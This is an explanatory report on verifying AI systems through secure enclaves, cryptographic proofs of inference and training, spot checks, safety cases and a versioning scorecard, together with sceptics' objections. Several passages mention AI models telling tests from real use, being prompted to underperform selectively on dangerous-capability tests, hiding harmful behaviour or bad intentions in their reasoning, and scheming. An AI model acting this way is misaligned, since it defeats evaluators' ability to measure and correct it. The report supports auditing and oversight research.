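By November 2026, researchers had tested a company's closed model in this way. The *Double Blind Evals* team included people from Google, the privacy group OpenMined, the auditing institute AVERI, Singapore's AI safety institute and MLCommons, which maintains the AILuminate safety tests. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave that combined an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The prompts came from a part of AILuminate that no model had ever seen, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its own staff judged. A separate test with the Singapore institute used private prompts about harmful content in that country.

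This was a large step up from OpenMined's 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, which used GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) and five rows of test data. Evidence also supports keeping tests secret. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of the 31 models it examined.

They also had to handle secret code, a problem that the Cambridge prototype mostly avoided by using a public model. Google wants to hide some of the code that runs its model, and an auditor may want to hide some of its test code. Neither side can safely approve code it can't read, since that code might copy secrets out of the enclave. The solution is to let each side black out parts of its code, provided that those parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list contains only basic operations, such as adding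 two arrays of numbers, that can't send data anywhere.

In the trial this only partly worked. Gemini's code relies on Google's own private functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so the auditors couldn't inspect everything, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped verify the evidence. The trial shows that two organisations can run a test this way without handing over their secrets, but it is much weaker evidence that the method would stop a developer determined to cheat.

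The trial also covered only the test. The procedure ends by shutting down the enclave and gives the public no way to check that the Gemini they use is the tested version. A complete GPU version of *Attestable Audits* would also need the inference protocol.

Running the model in a GPU enclave no longer costs a great deal. Published figures vary:

- *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion.
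- *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found longer delays, of about 21% for the model Mistral-7B and 27% to 30% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The two sources seem to disagree about whether the penalty is larger or smaller for large models. This is probably because Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The GPU finishes its part quickly, so encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU takes up more of the total time. Either way, the penalty is now less than a third for models that fit on one GPU, far below the fivefold penalty that Schnabl and colleagues expected.

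The largest models are harder to run in enclaves because they need many GPUs working together. Apple's service on Google Cloud suggests that enclaves can work at scale, but Trask and colleagues list tests across many machines as future work. They found that the main bottleneck had shifted from computing to the time people spent on legal agreements and on reviewing each other's code.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTune, a system that avoids the limits of enclaves by keeping most of the work outside them. It covers both running a model and fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose). The provider does the work on its normal machines, divides it into blocks and commits to a hash of the computation's state at the start and end of each. An enclave can later repeat a block from its starting state and check that it reaches the recorded end state. This suits training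 runs that are too large for any enclave. However, the user learns of a false result only afterwards, whereas Apple's phones refuse to send anything to a server that fails the check.

### Privacy from the operator, and what it costs

Apple's version of the design makes it hard for the company to see what its service is doing. Mortensen points out that engineers can't log in to a faulty server or read the request that caused a failure. Billing is also difficult, because charging per request means linking requests to customers. Apple can track fraud and abuse only roughly.

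The last of these is a serious objection for developers of very capable models. They search their records for people trying to build weapons or break into computers, which they can't do if they never see the questions. Some are moving in the opposite direction from Apple. InfoQ reports that customers who use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud must accept that their data will be kept for 30 days.

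But a service can prove which software it runs without hiding users' questions from its operator. The attested software could filter dangerous requests or save every conversation for 30 days, and its hash would go into the log like any other. Users could then confirm that the service keeps their data for only 30 days, as long as the deletion also happens inside software that the hardware measures.

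## The case for mathematical proofs of training and inference

With a mathematical proof, users don't have to trust the company that made the chip, as they do with an enclave. The developer can run the model on any machine and sends each answer with a proof that it came from weights the developer had already committed to. Anyone can check the proof, even years later, without a copy of the weights. Solberg (2026) argues in *Sable* that this is the only one of the main ways to verify an AI system's output that rests on cryptographic assumptions alone.

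The proof can also keep the weights secret. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, give the example of investigators who send test prompts to a hosted model to see whether it produces illegal content. The company could sanitise the answers before returning them, and it won't hand over the weights because they are a trade secret. A proof would show that the answers came from the real model without revealing its weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds two threats from outside the developer: a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, and an attacker who tampers with the answer on its way to the user. It also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

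### What the developer proves

The developer first publishes a commitment C to the model's weights. Later, a user sends an input x and receives an answer y. The developer then proves this statement:

There are weights W such that Commit(W) = C and F(W, x) = y.

F is the model's whole calculation. Everyone can see C, x and y, but only the developer knows W. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a full statement also includes the random seed r, and the second condition becomes F(W, x, r) = y. The developer must not choose r, or it could keep rerunning the model until it got an answer it liked.

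A useful proof system needs three properties. Completeness means an honest developer can always convince an honest checker of a true statement. Soundness means a dishonest developer has only a negligible chance of convincing anyone of a false one. Zero knowledge means the checker learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true. The developer would print C in the model's safety report, and each proof would then show that the answer came from the weights used to compute C.

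### Turning a network into arithmetic

Running a language model mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers. The model's weights are decimals, but proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around to zero when they reach a fixed prime number q, like the hours on a clock. The developer therefore multiplies every weight by a fixed scale and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.7316 becomes 732, and −0.25 becomes q − 250.

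Redoing every multiplication to check it would take as much work as running the model. Most of these systems avoid this with a method called sumcheck, which lets a checker verify a huge sum in a few steps. It suits neural networks because each number in the product of two matrices is a sum of products.

Suppose the developer has the formula g(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b + 3ab and claims that its values add up to 13 when a and b are each 0 or 1. (The four values are 1, 2, 3 and 7.) The check goes as follows:

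1. The developer adds up the values for b = 0 and b = 1, leaves a open, and sends the result, 3 + 7a. The checker tries a = 0 and a = 1, gets 3 and 10, and confirms that they add up to 13.
2. The checker picks a random value for a, say 5, which turns 3 + 7a into 38. The developer sends g(5, b), which is 11 + 16b. The checker tries b = 0 and b = 1, gets 11 and 27, and confirms that they add up to 38.
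3. The checker picks a random value for b, say 4, and gets 11 + 64 = 75. The original formula also gives g(5, 4) = 75, so the checker accepts.

If the developer had claimed 14, it would have had to send a different straight line in the first step. Two different lines meet at most at one point, so the checker's random choice almost always turns the lie into another false claim, which the later steps expose. Each round halves the number of values left to check, so 30 rounds are enough for a sum of about a billion values. In practice, the developer's software derives the checker's choices from a hash of its own earlier messages, so the user doesn't have to take part.

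*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how these checks fit together. The checker starts with a claim about the model's output. Sumcheck reduces it to a claim about the last layer's input and another about that layer's weights. That input is the previous layer's output, so sumcheck applies again, layer by layer, back to the prompt, which the checker knows. For each claim about weights, the developer gives a short proof that it agrees with C. Zero-knowledge versions add random numbers to hide the weights throughout.

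### Why rounding and non-linear steps are costly

Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication, but a neural network also contains functions that don't reduce to either. For these, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries.

The hardest function is softmax, which turns a row of scores into proportions that add up to one. Each result depends on every score in the row, and no table could list all the combinations. Sun and colleagues subtract the same number from every score in a row, chosen so that the exponentials of the results add up to one. The developer can then prove each exponential separately and check the total. Sun and colleagues also split each number into digits. Since exp(−347) = exp(−300) × exp(−40) × exp(−7), three tables of ten entries can replace one table of a thousand. Even with a similar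 method, softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time in Liang and colleagues' tests. This is because a model calculates scores for pairs of tokens, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length.

Rounding causes a different problem. Different chips can give slightly different results for the same decimal calculation, as the developers of Open-1B found with training, and one small difference can change a word and everything after it. Solberg therefore converts the model into a version that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version to users. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba, had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text. Task scores suffered less, and the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge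 and school mathematics.

The proof covers only the whole-number version, so a developer whose safety report relies on tests of the original model can't simply apply those results to the version it serves with proofs. It would need to run the tests again.

The wrap-around arithmetic also gives a dishonest developer a way to cheat. On a clock with 97 numbers, 100 and 3 look the same, so the developer could pass one off as the other. Older systems such as zkLLM use primes so large that numbers never wrap, but this makes the calculations slow. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, which suits ordinary processors, and adds checks that no number in the calculation is large enough to wrap. A proof for 16,384 tokens of text involves about 700 billion table lookups.

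### The cost of proving an answer

The computation needed for these proofs has fallen quickly since 2024. Sun and colleagues reported that zkLLM could prove a full calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, later timed zkLLM on the smaller Llama-2-7B, using a consumer GPU. Two systems from November 2026, Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, handle much larger models.

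| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters) |
| What the proof covers | One full calculation | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | One token after a 1,024-token prompt |
| GPU | RTX 3090 | RTX PRO 6000 | H100 |
| Time to prove | 388.3 seconds | 92.5 seconds | 58.8 seconds |
| Time to verify | 2.36 seconds | 19 seconds | About 21 seconds |
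| Size of proof | 183 kB | 134.8 MiB | About 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the GPUs and the amounts of text differ. The size for zkLLM comes from its original paper, not from the later timing. After adjusting for model size and text length, Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM.

Proving an answer still takes far more computing than producing it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to compute it, and a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Enclaves slow a model by less than a third, but users have to trust the hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) argues that cheaper proofs will require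 both hardware acceleration and better proof systems.

Sable is fast partly because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open models, whose weights are already public.

NanoZK proves each layer of a model separately and links the proofs with hashes, so that the output of one layer has to match the input of the next. Many machines can prove different layers at once, and the proofs for a 12-layer model total only about 83 KB. Wang tested it only at very small sizes, though. The largest complete layer was 128 numbers wide and took 94.2 seconds on a CPU. GPT-2's layers are 768 wide, and Wang's figures for a model of that size (about 14 minutes, or two minutes with 12 GPUs) are projections.

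Other researchers are trying to avoid the switch to whole numbers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a method for proving answers from a model in its normal decimal format, including answers that depend on hidden instructions. A proof took about 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the argument that the proof reveals no hidden information is still incomplete.

### Checking a random sample of steps

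A developer can save most of this cost by letting the checker test only some of the steps. It commits to every intermediate result, and the checker then picks steps at random and recalculates them. If the developer has altered a share p of the steps, one random check misses the fraud with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching it is therefore

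1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the developer altered 1% of the steps, 300 random checks would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This holds whether the calculation has a million steps or a trillion, which makes spot checks attractive for very large models. But they work poorly when very few steps are altered. If the developer altered only 0.01% of the steps, the same confidence would require about 30,000 checks. Finding one altered step among a billion would take about three billion random checks, which is more work than repeating the whole calculation.

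A full proof doesn't have this weakness. Sumcheck extends the original values into a formula that can also be evaluated at a vast number of other points, and one wrong entry changes the formula's value at almost all of them. Checking a single random point is therefore nearly certain to expose the error.

The lightest recent protocol, from Anchuri and colleagues, relies on spot checks along a random path through the neural network. The user picks a random node (a unit of the network) in the output, recalculates it from the nodes that feed into it, picks one of those at random, and continues back to the input. Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking individual nodes at random, but different models calculate almost the same values in their early layers, so such a check could easily miss that one model had been substituted for another. On Llama-2-7B, with the same GPU they used to time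 zkLLM, committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds and verifying a path took 12.44 milliseconds. The proof was about 3.4 MB.

The protocol gives up considerable security for this speed. The user sees the weights along the path, so it isn't zero-knowledge. It also doesn't provide full soundness. The formal argument covers only a provider that runs a substantially different model and records its calculation honestly. If a provider alters one node in a layer of 4,096, the width of Llama-2-7B's main layers, a single path has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of detecting the change. By the formula above, a 95% chance would take about 12,000 paths.

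Anchuri and colleagues also tried more sophisticated ways to cheat. In about 3.5 million path checks on a Llama model, none of their forged calculations came close to passing. This result is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks they thought of. They mainly compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base model. A compressed copy of the same model, which a host might use to save money, could be harder to detect.

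Spot checks may be more useful for choosing which answers to prove in full. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, full proofs of 300 randomly chosen answers would have about a 95% chance of exposing it, and would cost less than $20 at Sable's price. The provider would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones it had to prove. Such checks would discourage routine cheating, but they wouldn't protect a user whose answer wasn't selected.

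An auditor could also check only some of the model's layers for each answer. Wang suggests choosing the layers that most influence the result. These covered about 10 percentage points more of the model's total sensitivity than a random half of the layers did. But a provider that can guess which layers the auditor will skip can alter them, so the auditor has to keep the choice secret.

### Proofs about training

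A proof of training would show that a model's weights came from a declared method and dataset. This is much harder than proving that a model produced a particular answer, because a complete proof has to cover every step of a long training process. In each step, the computer runs the model, works out how every weight should change, and updates the weights.

Liang and colleagues compare earlier attempts, all on small models. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image-recognition network with about 10 million parameters. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. Another system took 100 hours to prove that a model with 41,000 parameters was trained with a particular privacy method. Other systems prove steps of fine-tuning, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

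*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, proves how well the finished model does on a test and doesn't cover the training run, despite the words "proof of training" in its title. The auditor first decides how to score the test, and the developer then commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the questions only after that, so the developer can't train the model to answer them. The developer then proves the model's score, which takes the same amount of computation however long the training took.

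A mathematical proof could close one gap in attestation by showing that the committed model got a particular score, though not that the test measured anything important about safety. The score has to come from a formula, such as the probability the model gives to a refusal. Many safety tests rely on people or other models to judge long answers, and such judgments would be much harder to fit into a proof. The developer also sees the questions during the test, so the auditor needs new ones each time.

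Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, with verification in under half a second. They timed the separate operations on synthetic data of the right dimensions, estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes, and added up the results for texts of 512 tokens. The totals are useful estimates, but they don't come from proofs of real models, and a complete system might be slower.

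### Committing to the training data

A developer could also commit to its training data before training starts. It would enter the hash of each document in a Merkle tree, like the software releases in a transparency log, and publish only the root. Shen and colleagues suggest research on proofs that every later training step used only data consistent with such a commitment. The developer could then answer the novelist's question without publishing the dataset. If her book was in the data, an inclusion proof would show it. If the tree listed the hashes in numerical order, the developer could show that the book was absent by revealing the two neighbouring entries that its hash would have fallen between.

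However, Shen and colleagues point out that these methods depend on exact matches. A copy of the novel with one typing error or a different line break has a completely different hash. The developer could therefore train on a copy with trivial changes, or on a translation, and still prove truthfully that her file was not in the data. Splitting the book into sentences would catch some near-copies, but not a paraphrase.

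It is often unclear whether a text was "in" the training data. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that models can reproduce a passage by combining fragments, even when none of its word sequences appeared in their training data. They expect exact cryptographic methods to work mainly for information with only one possible form, such as the date of training. A commitment to the data could still help in court, because the developer could not change the dataset after an author sued.

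### What is possible at frontier scale

FlashProve has come closest to the size of the leading models, with its work on Llama 4 Maverick. That model is no longer among the most capable, but it has more than 12 times as many parameters as the models Solberg tested. It uses only about 16 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computation needed. FlashProve can process 24 requests together at about 111 tokens a second, or roughly nine seconds for each 1,024-token text.

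In comparing FlashProve with Sable, Solberg explains that FlashProve's proofs cover less than a user might expect. By default, each proof shows only that a single token was the one the model rated most likely. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use, and it can't detect whether the provider cut a reply short. Sable checks both, but for smaller models and without hiding the weights. FlashProve's developers used the proof checker Lean to prove that their protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, but they have tested the software that implements it without proving it correct.

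If users do more of the checking, the provider can avoid almost all the extra computation. With *Maverick* (2026), which shares its name with the Llama model, the user's device checks the server's multiplications as the answer arrives, and the server does no work beyond running the model. The device must store 3.3 GB of data for Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB. That data includes the table the model uses to turn tokens into numbers, so the method doesn't keep all of the weights secret.

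A developer with a model of this size could therefore commit to its weights now and prove a sample of its answers within minutes, if it served a whole-number version of the model. Proving every answer would take many times as much computing as serving the model alone. Proofs of training are much further away. The largest network for which Liang and colleagues list a proof of actual training steps is about 40,000 times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick.

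## The case that verification misses the main safety questions

A developer could prove that every answer came from the model it claims to run, and that model could still be dangerous. Sceptics of verification mostly accept that hashes, enclaves and proofs can work. They object that these tools confirm facts such as which weights are running, while the decision to release a model depends on harder questions, including whether the model would try to escape human control and how much risk the public should bear.

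### Claims too vague to check

Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes the most direct version of this objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra works at METR, which would probably gain from a boom in verification. The post appeared in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted against people's intentions. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some training to improve safety, and people were discussing how outsiders could verify promises to slow down further.

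A claim must be precise before anyone can confirm or refute it, and Cotra considers companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI far too general. No company's public claims cover all the important questions either. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the model to pass those tests.

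Developers read models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model may learn to hide such signs if training penalises them. Many companies therefore say they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on this reasoning, according to *Total research transparency would be nice*, another of Cotra's posts. A tamper-evident training log could show exactly how much pressure a company applied, but not whether it was too much, because there is no agreed limit.

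Cotra would rather have companies and outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Investigators would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about a risk and testing them in varied ways. Readers would still have to trust them not to lie, but could form their own view of what the evidence means. Rival companies could learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists with less to gain from fast development could join the debate about standards. Publication would also make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient investigator, since readers could see how little they had examined.

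Current practice falls far short of this. When METR prepared its Frontier Risk Report, it could ask the companies only questions with an obvious link to the risk of misaligned AI, so it could not simply ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the material. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

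METR has since outlined the questions that outside investigators of AI misbehaviour should answer and the access they might need. Its report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face came closer to Cotra's ideal, though METR published its methods without its prompts or code.

But some useful claims are already precise enough to verify. Checking a promise not to train any model with more than a stated number of operations doesn't require a science of AI deception, and an agreement between rivals to slow down might well rest on such promises. Cotra also expects verification to become easy once people agree which practices matter. The companion post discusses Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly and let researchers see almost all of each other's work. Outsiders could then see for themselves whether a company was following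 a rule. Cotra concedes that companies would lose enormously valuable secrets, and expects a more limited system based on outside audits. The objection is therefore mainly about which work should come first, and it is strongest against verifying broad assurances of safety.

### Permission to use a system

Even a precise, true claim about a model may not settle whether anyone should use the model. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues against making an explanation of a model's inner workings the decisive condition for its use. The paper criticises excessive reliance on interpretability research, which tries to provide such explanations, but much of its argument also applies to attestation and cryptographic proofs.

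A model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In one experiment, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on one complex management problem those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. A hospital might sensibly let a model draft letters but forbid it to diagnose patients, even though the weights have the same hash in both cases. Permission therefore has to be for a particular use.

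Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think. They rely on exams, supervised practice, records of results and the power to withdraw permission. Understanding a model also doesn't guarantee that it will behave better. In one clinical setting, researchers found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well hazards could be detected in a model's internal activity and how well the model acted on them in its answers.

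Konrad and colleagues conclude that AI needs more kinds of verification. They would examine each use of a model, d, for six safeguards:

- most real use stays within the authorised purpose
- someone can check the outputs
- someone watches for failures after release
- a named party is responsible
- people affected can get reasons and appeal
- there are set conditions for withdrawing the system

Each safeguard gets a 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and a 0 if not. The result is the lowest of the six scores:

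VC(d) = min(v1, v2, v3, v4, v5, v6)

A system with every safeguard except monitoring therefore scores 0 and is not authorised, whereas averaging would give it 0.83. Monitoring is often missing. A 2024 review found that only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, or 9%, had a forward-looking study of their performance after release.

Attestation would help with only some of these safeguards. It could show that the authorised version is still running, which would make monitoring results easier to interpret, but it wouldn't give patients a way to appeal. The scoring also has a weakness, because a hospital might earn a 1 for a well-documented appeals process that almost never changes a decision.

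### Openness without consequences

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford argue more broadly that seeing inside a system isn't enough to understand and govern it. They write that exposure changes little if the people responsible can't be shamed or punished, and give the example of data brokers, whose business has so far withstood calls for openness. An organisation can also hide an important fact by releasing so many documents that nobody finds it. Even the full code and training data would show a changing system at only one moment, and would leave out the people who build and use it. *Transparent to whom*, from the same year, adds that holding an algorithm to account requires a critical audience.

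This argument seems stronger against disclosure, where Shen and colleagues found a similar impact gap, than against built-in checks. If a phone blocks a question from going to an unapproved server, the check has an effect even without a critical audience. However, this works only for conditions that a program can test, and a phone can't detect that a developer's promise to pause has become too weak.

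Michael Power's *The Audit Society* raises the possibility that checks become a ritual. It examines the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, as it spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Auditors often can't examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's controls over it, and the organisation learns to produce the records they want. The public may then feel reassured even though the work is no better.

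That is a problem for supporters of AI audits who cite finance as a model. An article in Fortune (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act argues that independent verification could become a trusted signal, as financial audits did, and give insurers a basis for covering catastrophic AI risks. If Power is right, people could come to trust the signal before it is reliable.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a culture of "paper safety", in which audits covered only process and people assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Hashes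 and signatures would not have exposed these errors, because the documents were genuine.

A better check might still have helped. Haddon-Cave's review found the errors by examining the substance of the safety case, which an independent adviser could presumably have done before the crash. Power (2019) later concluded in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that auditing does not inherently undermine the values of the organisations it examines and may even strengthen them.

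### Five claims about a model

The sceptics are right about some claims but not others. Konrad and colleagues distinguish formal checks, which settle questions within a defined system such as cryptography, from empirical checks, which use observation to estimate probabilities. They add institutional checks for decisions that affect people's rights and opportunities. A full case for a model's safety would probably need all three.

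| Claim | Can it take a checkable form? | What judgement remains |
|---|---|---|
| These weights are running | Yes, with a hash and either attestation or a proof | Whether the hidden instructions and filters also match |
| This dataset was used | Partly; outsiders can replay training on published data, but full proofs work only for small networks | Whether altered copies count as the same text, and whether the data was suitable |
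| This test gave this score | Yes, if a program can mark the answers | Whether the test measures the danger |
| The model has no hidden harmful behaviour | Only in narrower forms, such as "this search found none" | Whether the search would have found it |
| The risk is acceptably low | Only the evidence behind it | How much risk to accept, and who decides |

A genuine test score can mislead, because models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at this, compared with 0.92 for people. Given one transcript of a test and one of real use, a model with that score would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, while guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, and newer ones may well be better. Other researchers have shown that people can train or prompt a model to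 underperform selectively on tests of dangerous abilities, and an enclave would sign the resulting score like any other.

Showing that a model has no hidden harmful behaviour is much harder, because the claim covers everything the model might do. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens. Nobody can test them all, and a proof covering them would need a formal definition of "harmful", which nobody has. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, expect formal methods to be hard to apply to general-purpose neural networks because of their complexity.

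Testing a random sample of prompts can only give a statistical limit on the rate of harmful answers. If 10,000 prompts produce no harmful answers, the rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of seeing none, (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, is about 5%. Over a billion requests, that limit would still allow about 300,000 harmful answers. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true of a model that conceals harmful behavior during testing.

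Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, gives this as a reason for outside evaluators to have deeper access. It wants them to be able to examine a model's internal activity and adjust it during tests, so that they don't depend on what the model writes. The upper AI Assurance Levels would give auditors much of this access. Auditors could then report something checkable, such as that a named team with full access searched for a particular kind of deception for six weeks and found none. Readers would still have to judge how likely the team was to find such deception if it existed.

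Deciding that a risk is acceptable involves values as well as evidence. Feakins and colleagues explain that British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company may stop reducing a risk when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Even for a nuclear plant, deciding when that point has been reached takes judgement. For an AI system with a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the harm may seem infinite, and multiplying it by the probability doesn't give a usable answer.

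People also disagree about which harms count. California's SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while an influential proposal for AI safety cases that Feakins and colleagues discuss refers to thousands of deaths. Better measurements can't settle this disagreement. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method could reduce a model's scheming, or covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Other researchers can check those figures by repeating the tests, but the tests can't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues want regulators and users, as well as developers, to help decide how much remaining risk to tolerate.

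### Better-informed disagreement

Supporters of verification can accept all this and still argue that debates about hidden behaviour and acceptable risk are more useful when people know which model, data and test results they are discussing. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model deceived its users, but the developer can't reproduce the result. They may have tested different versions. If both had signed records of the weights and instructions they used, they could rule that out and examine the tests.

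Verification would also help Cotra's proposal. Readers of a published investigation have to trust that its transcripts are real, but a signed record could show that a particular model produced them. A verified training dataset would let investigators search for planted triggers and check whether the model had already seen the test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods that protect both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets, which makes it easier to keep test questions unseen.

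Verification could also distract people from the harder questions. A company has reason to prove what is easy and flattering, and a long list of valid hashes might reassure readers about dangers the hashes don't address. Publishing a hash takes so little computing that it can hardly displace safety research. But proving every answer, even with Sable or FlashProve, would take roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing as producing it, and some of that computing could go to better tests.

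### A safety argument with checkable steps

One way to settle the dispute would be to write out a complete safety argument and see how much of it outsiders can check. Feakins and colleagues sketch one as a diagram. The top level states the goal that the system does not lead to a catastrophe. The next level lists two dangers: that the model helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and that it only pretends to share its developers' aims. Each danger branches into safeguards during development, at release and afterwards, and every branch ends in evidence.

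Some critics say existing AI safety cases concentrate too much on tests of the finished model. They point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and not merely because it didn't crash in tests. Reliable records of training would therefore matter more in the kind of safety case these critics favour than in one based mainly on final tests.

A much simplified argument about biological weapons might run as follows:

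1. The developer removed dangerous biology texts from the training data.
2. It trained the model on that data and nothing else.
3. The model failed a test of weapons knowledge.
4. The test would have revealed such knowledge if the model had it.
5. The tested model is the one in use.

If proofs of training became practical, outsiders could largely verify four of these steps, but not the fifth, the quality of the test. Suppose a reader who relies on the developer's word gives each of the four a 95% chance of being true and the fifth a 60% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.95^4 × 0.6, or about 49%. Perfect proof of the four steps would raise it to 60%. A better test, to which the reader gave a 90% chance, would raise it to 73% without any proof.

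These invented numbers support the sceptics, but the result depends on how much the reader trusts the developer. If each of the four steps has only a 70% chance of being true, the whole argument starts with about a 14% chance of being true. The better test raises that to only 22%, while proof still raises it to 60%. People who disagree about the value of verification may therefore disagree mostly about how honest and careful developers are. Even a perfect argument of this kind would not settle whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

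Researchers could replace the invented numbers with an experiment. They could plant hidden behaviours in some models and write a safety argument for every model, putting false or mistaken statements in some of the arguments. One group of reviewers would get verified records, and another would get only the developers' statements. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if the group with verified records caught no more of the dangerous models, while catching many more would show that verification helps with the harder questions too.

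A safety argument also has to be updated as the system changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that continuous updates could overwhelm reviewers with evidence, and that automatically revising the argument when a model's behaviour changes is computationally difficult. It calls for better automation, common standards for the tools, and agreement on trusted sources of live safety data. Signed records from the running service could provide some of that data.

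## Can outsiders tell whether the tested model is the one in use?

A safety report describes the model the developer tested, and disclosure laws and basic audits largely assume that users get the same one. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of how far outsiders can check this. It covers nine developers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting services, including AWS Bedrock, Together AI and Replicate.

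### The scorecard

The scorecard has 29 questions about each developer, covering topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and whether safety tests are tied to particular versions. Most questions are scored 0 or 1 and a few can earn more, for a maximum total of 37 points. One author scored every company using public documents and ordinary access to its API, the interface through which other software uses a model, and the other checked whether the evidence supported each score. When all nine developers scored zero on a question, the two authors searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

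The average was 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8.

| What outsiders can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Version names or dates in the API | 9 of 9 |
| A public change log | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results given as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each product name points to | 2 of 9 |
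| Change notes that flag safety-related changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| Content rules tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |
| A way to trace an answer to the evaluation that covers it | 0 of 9 |

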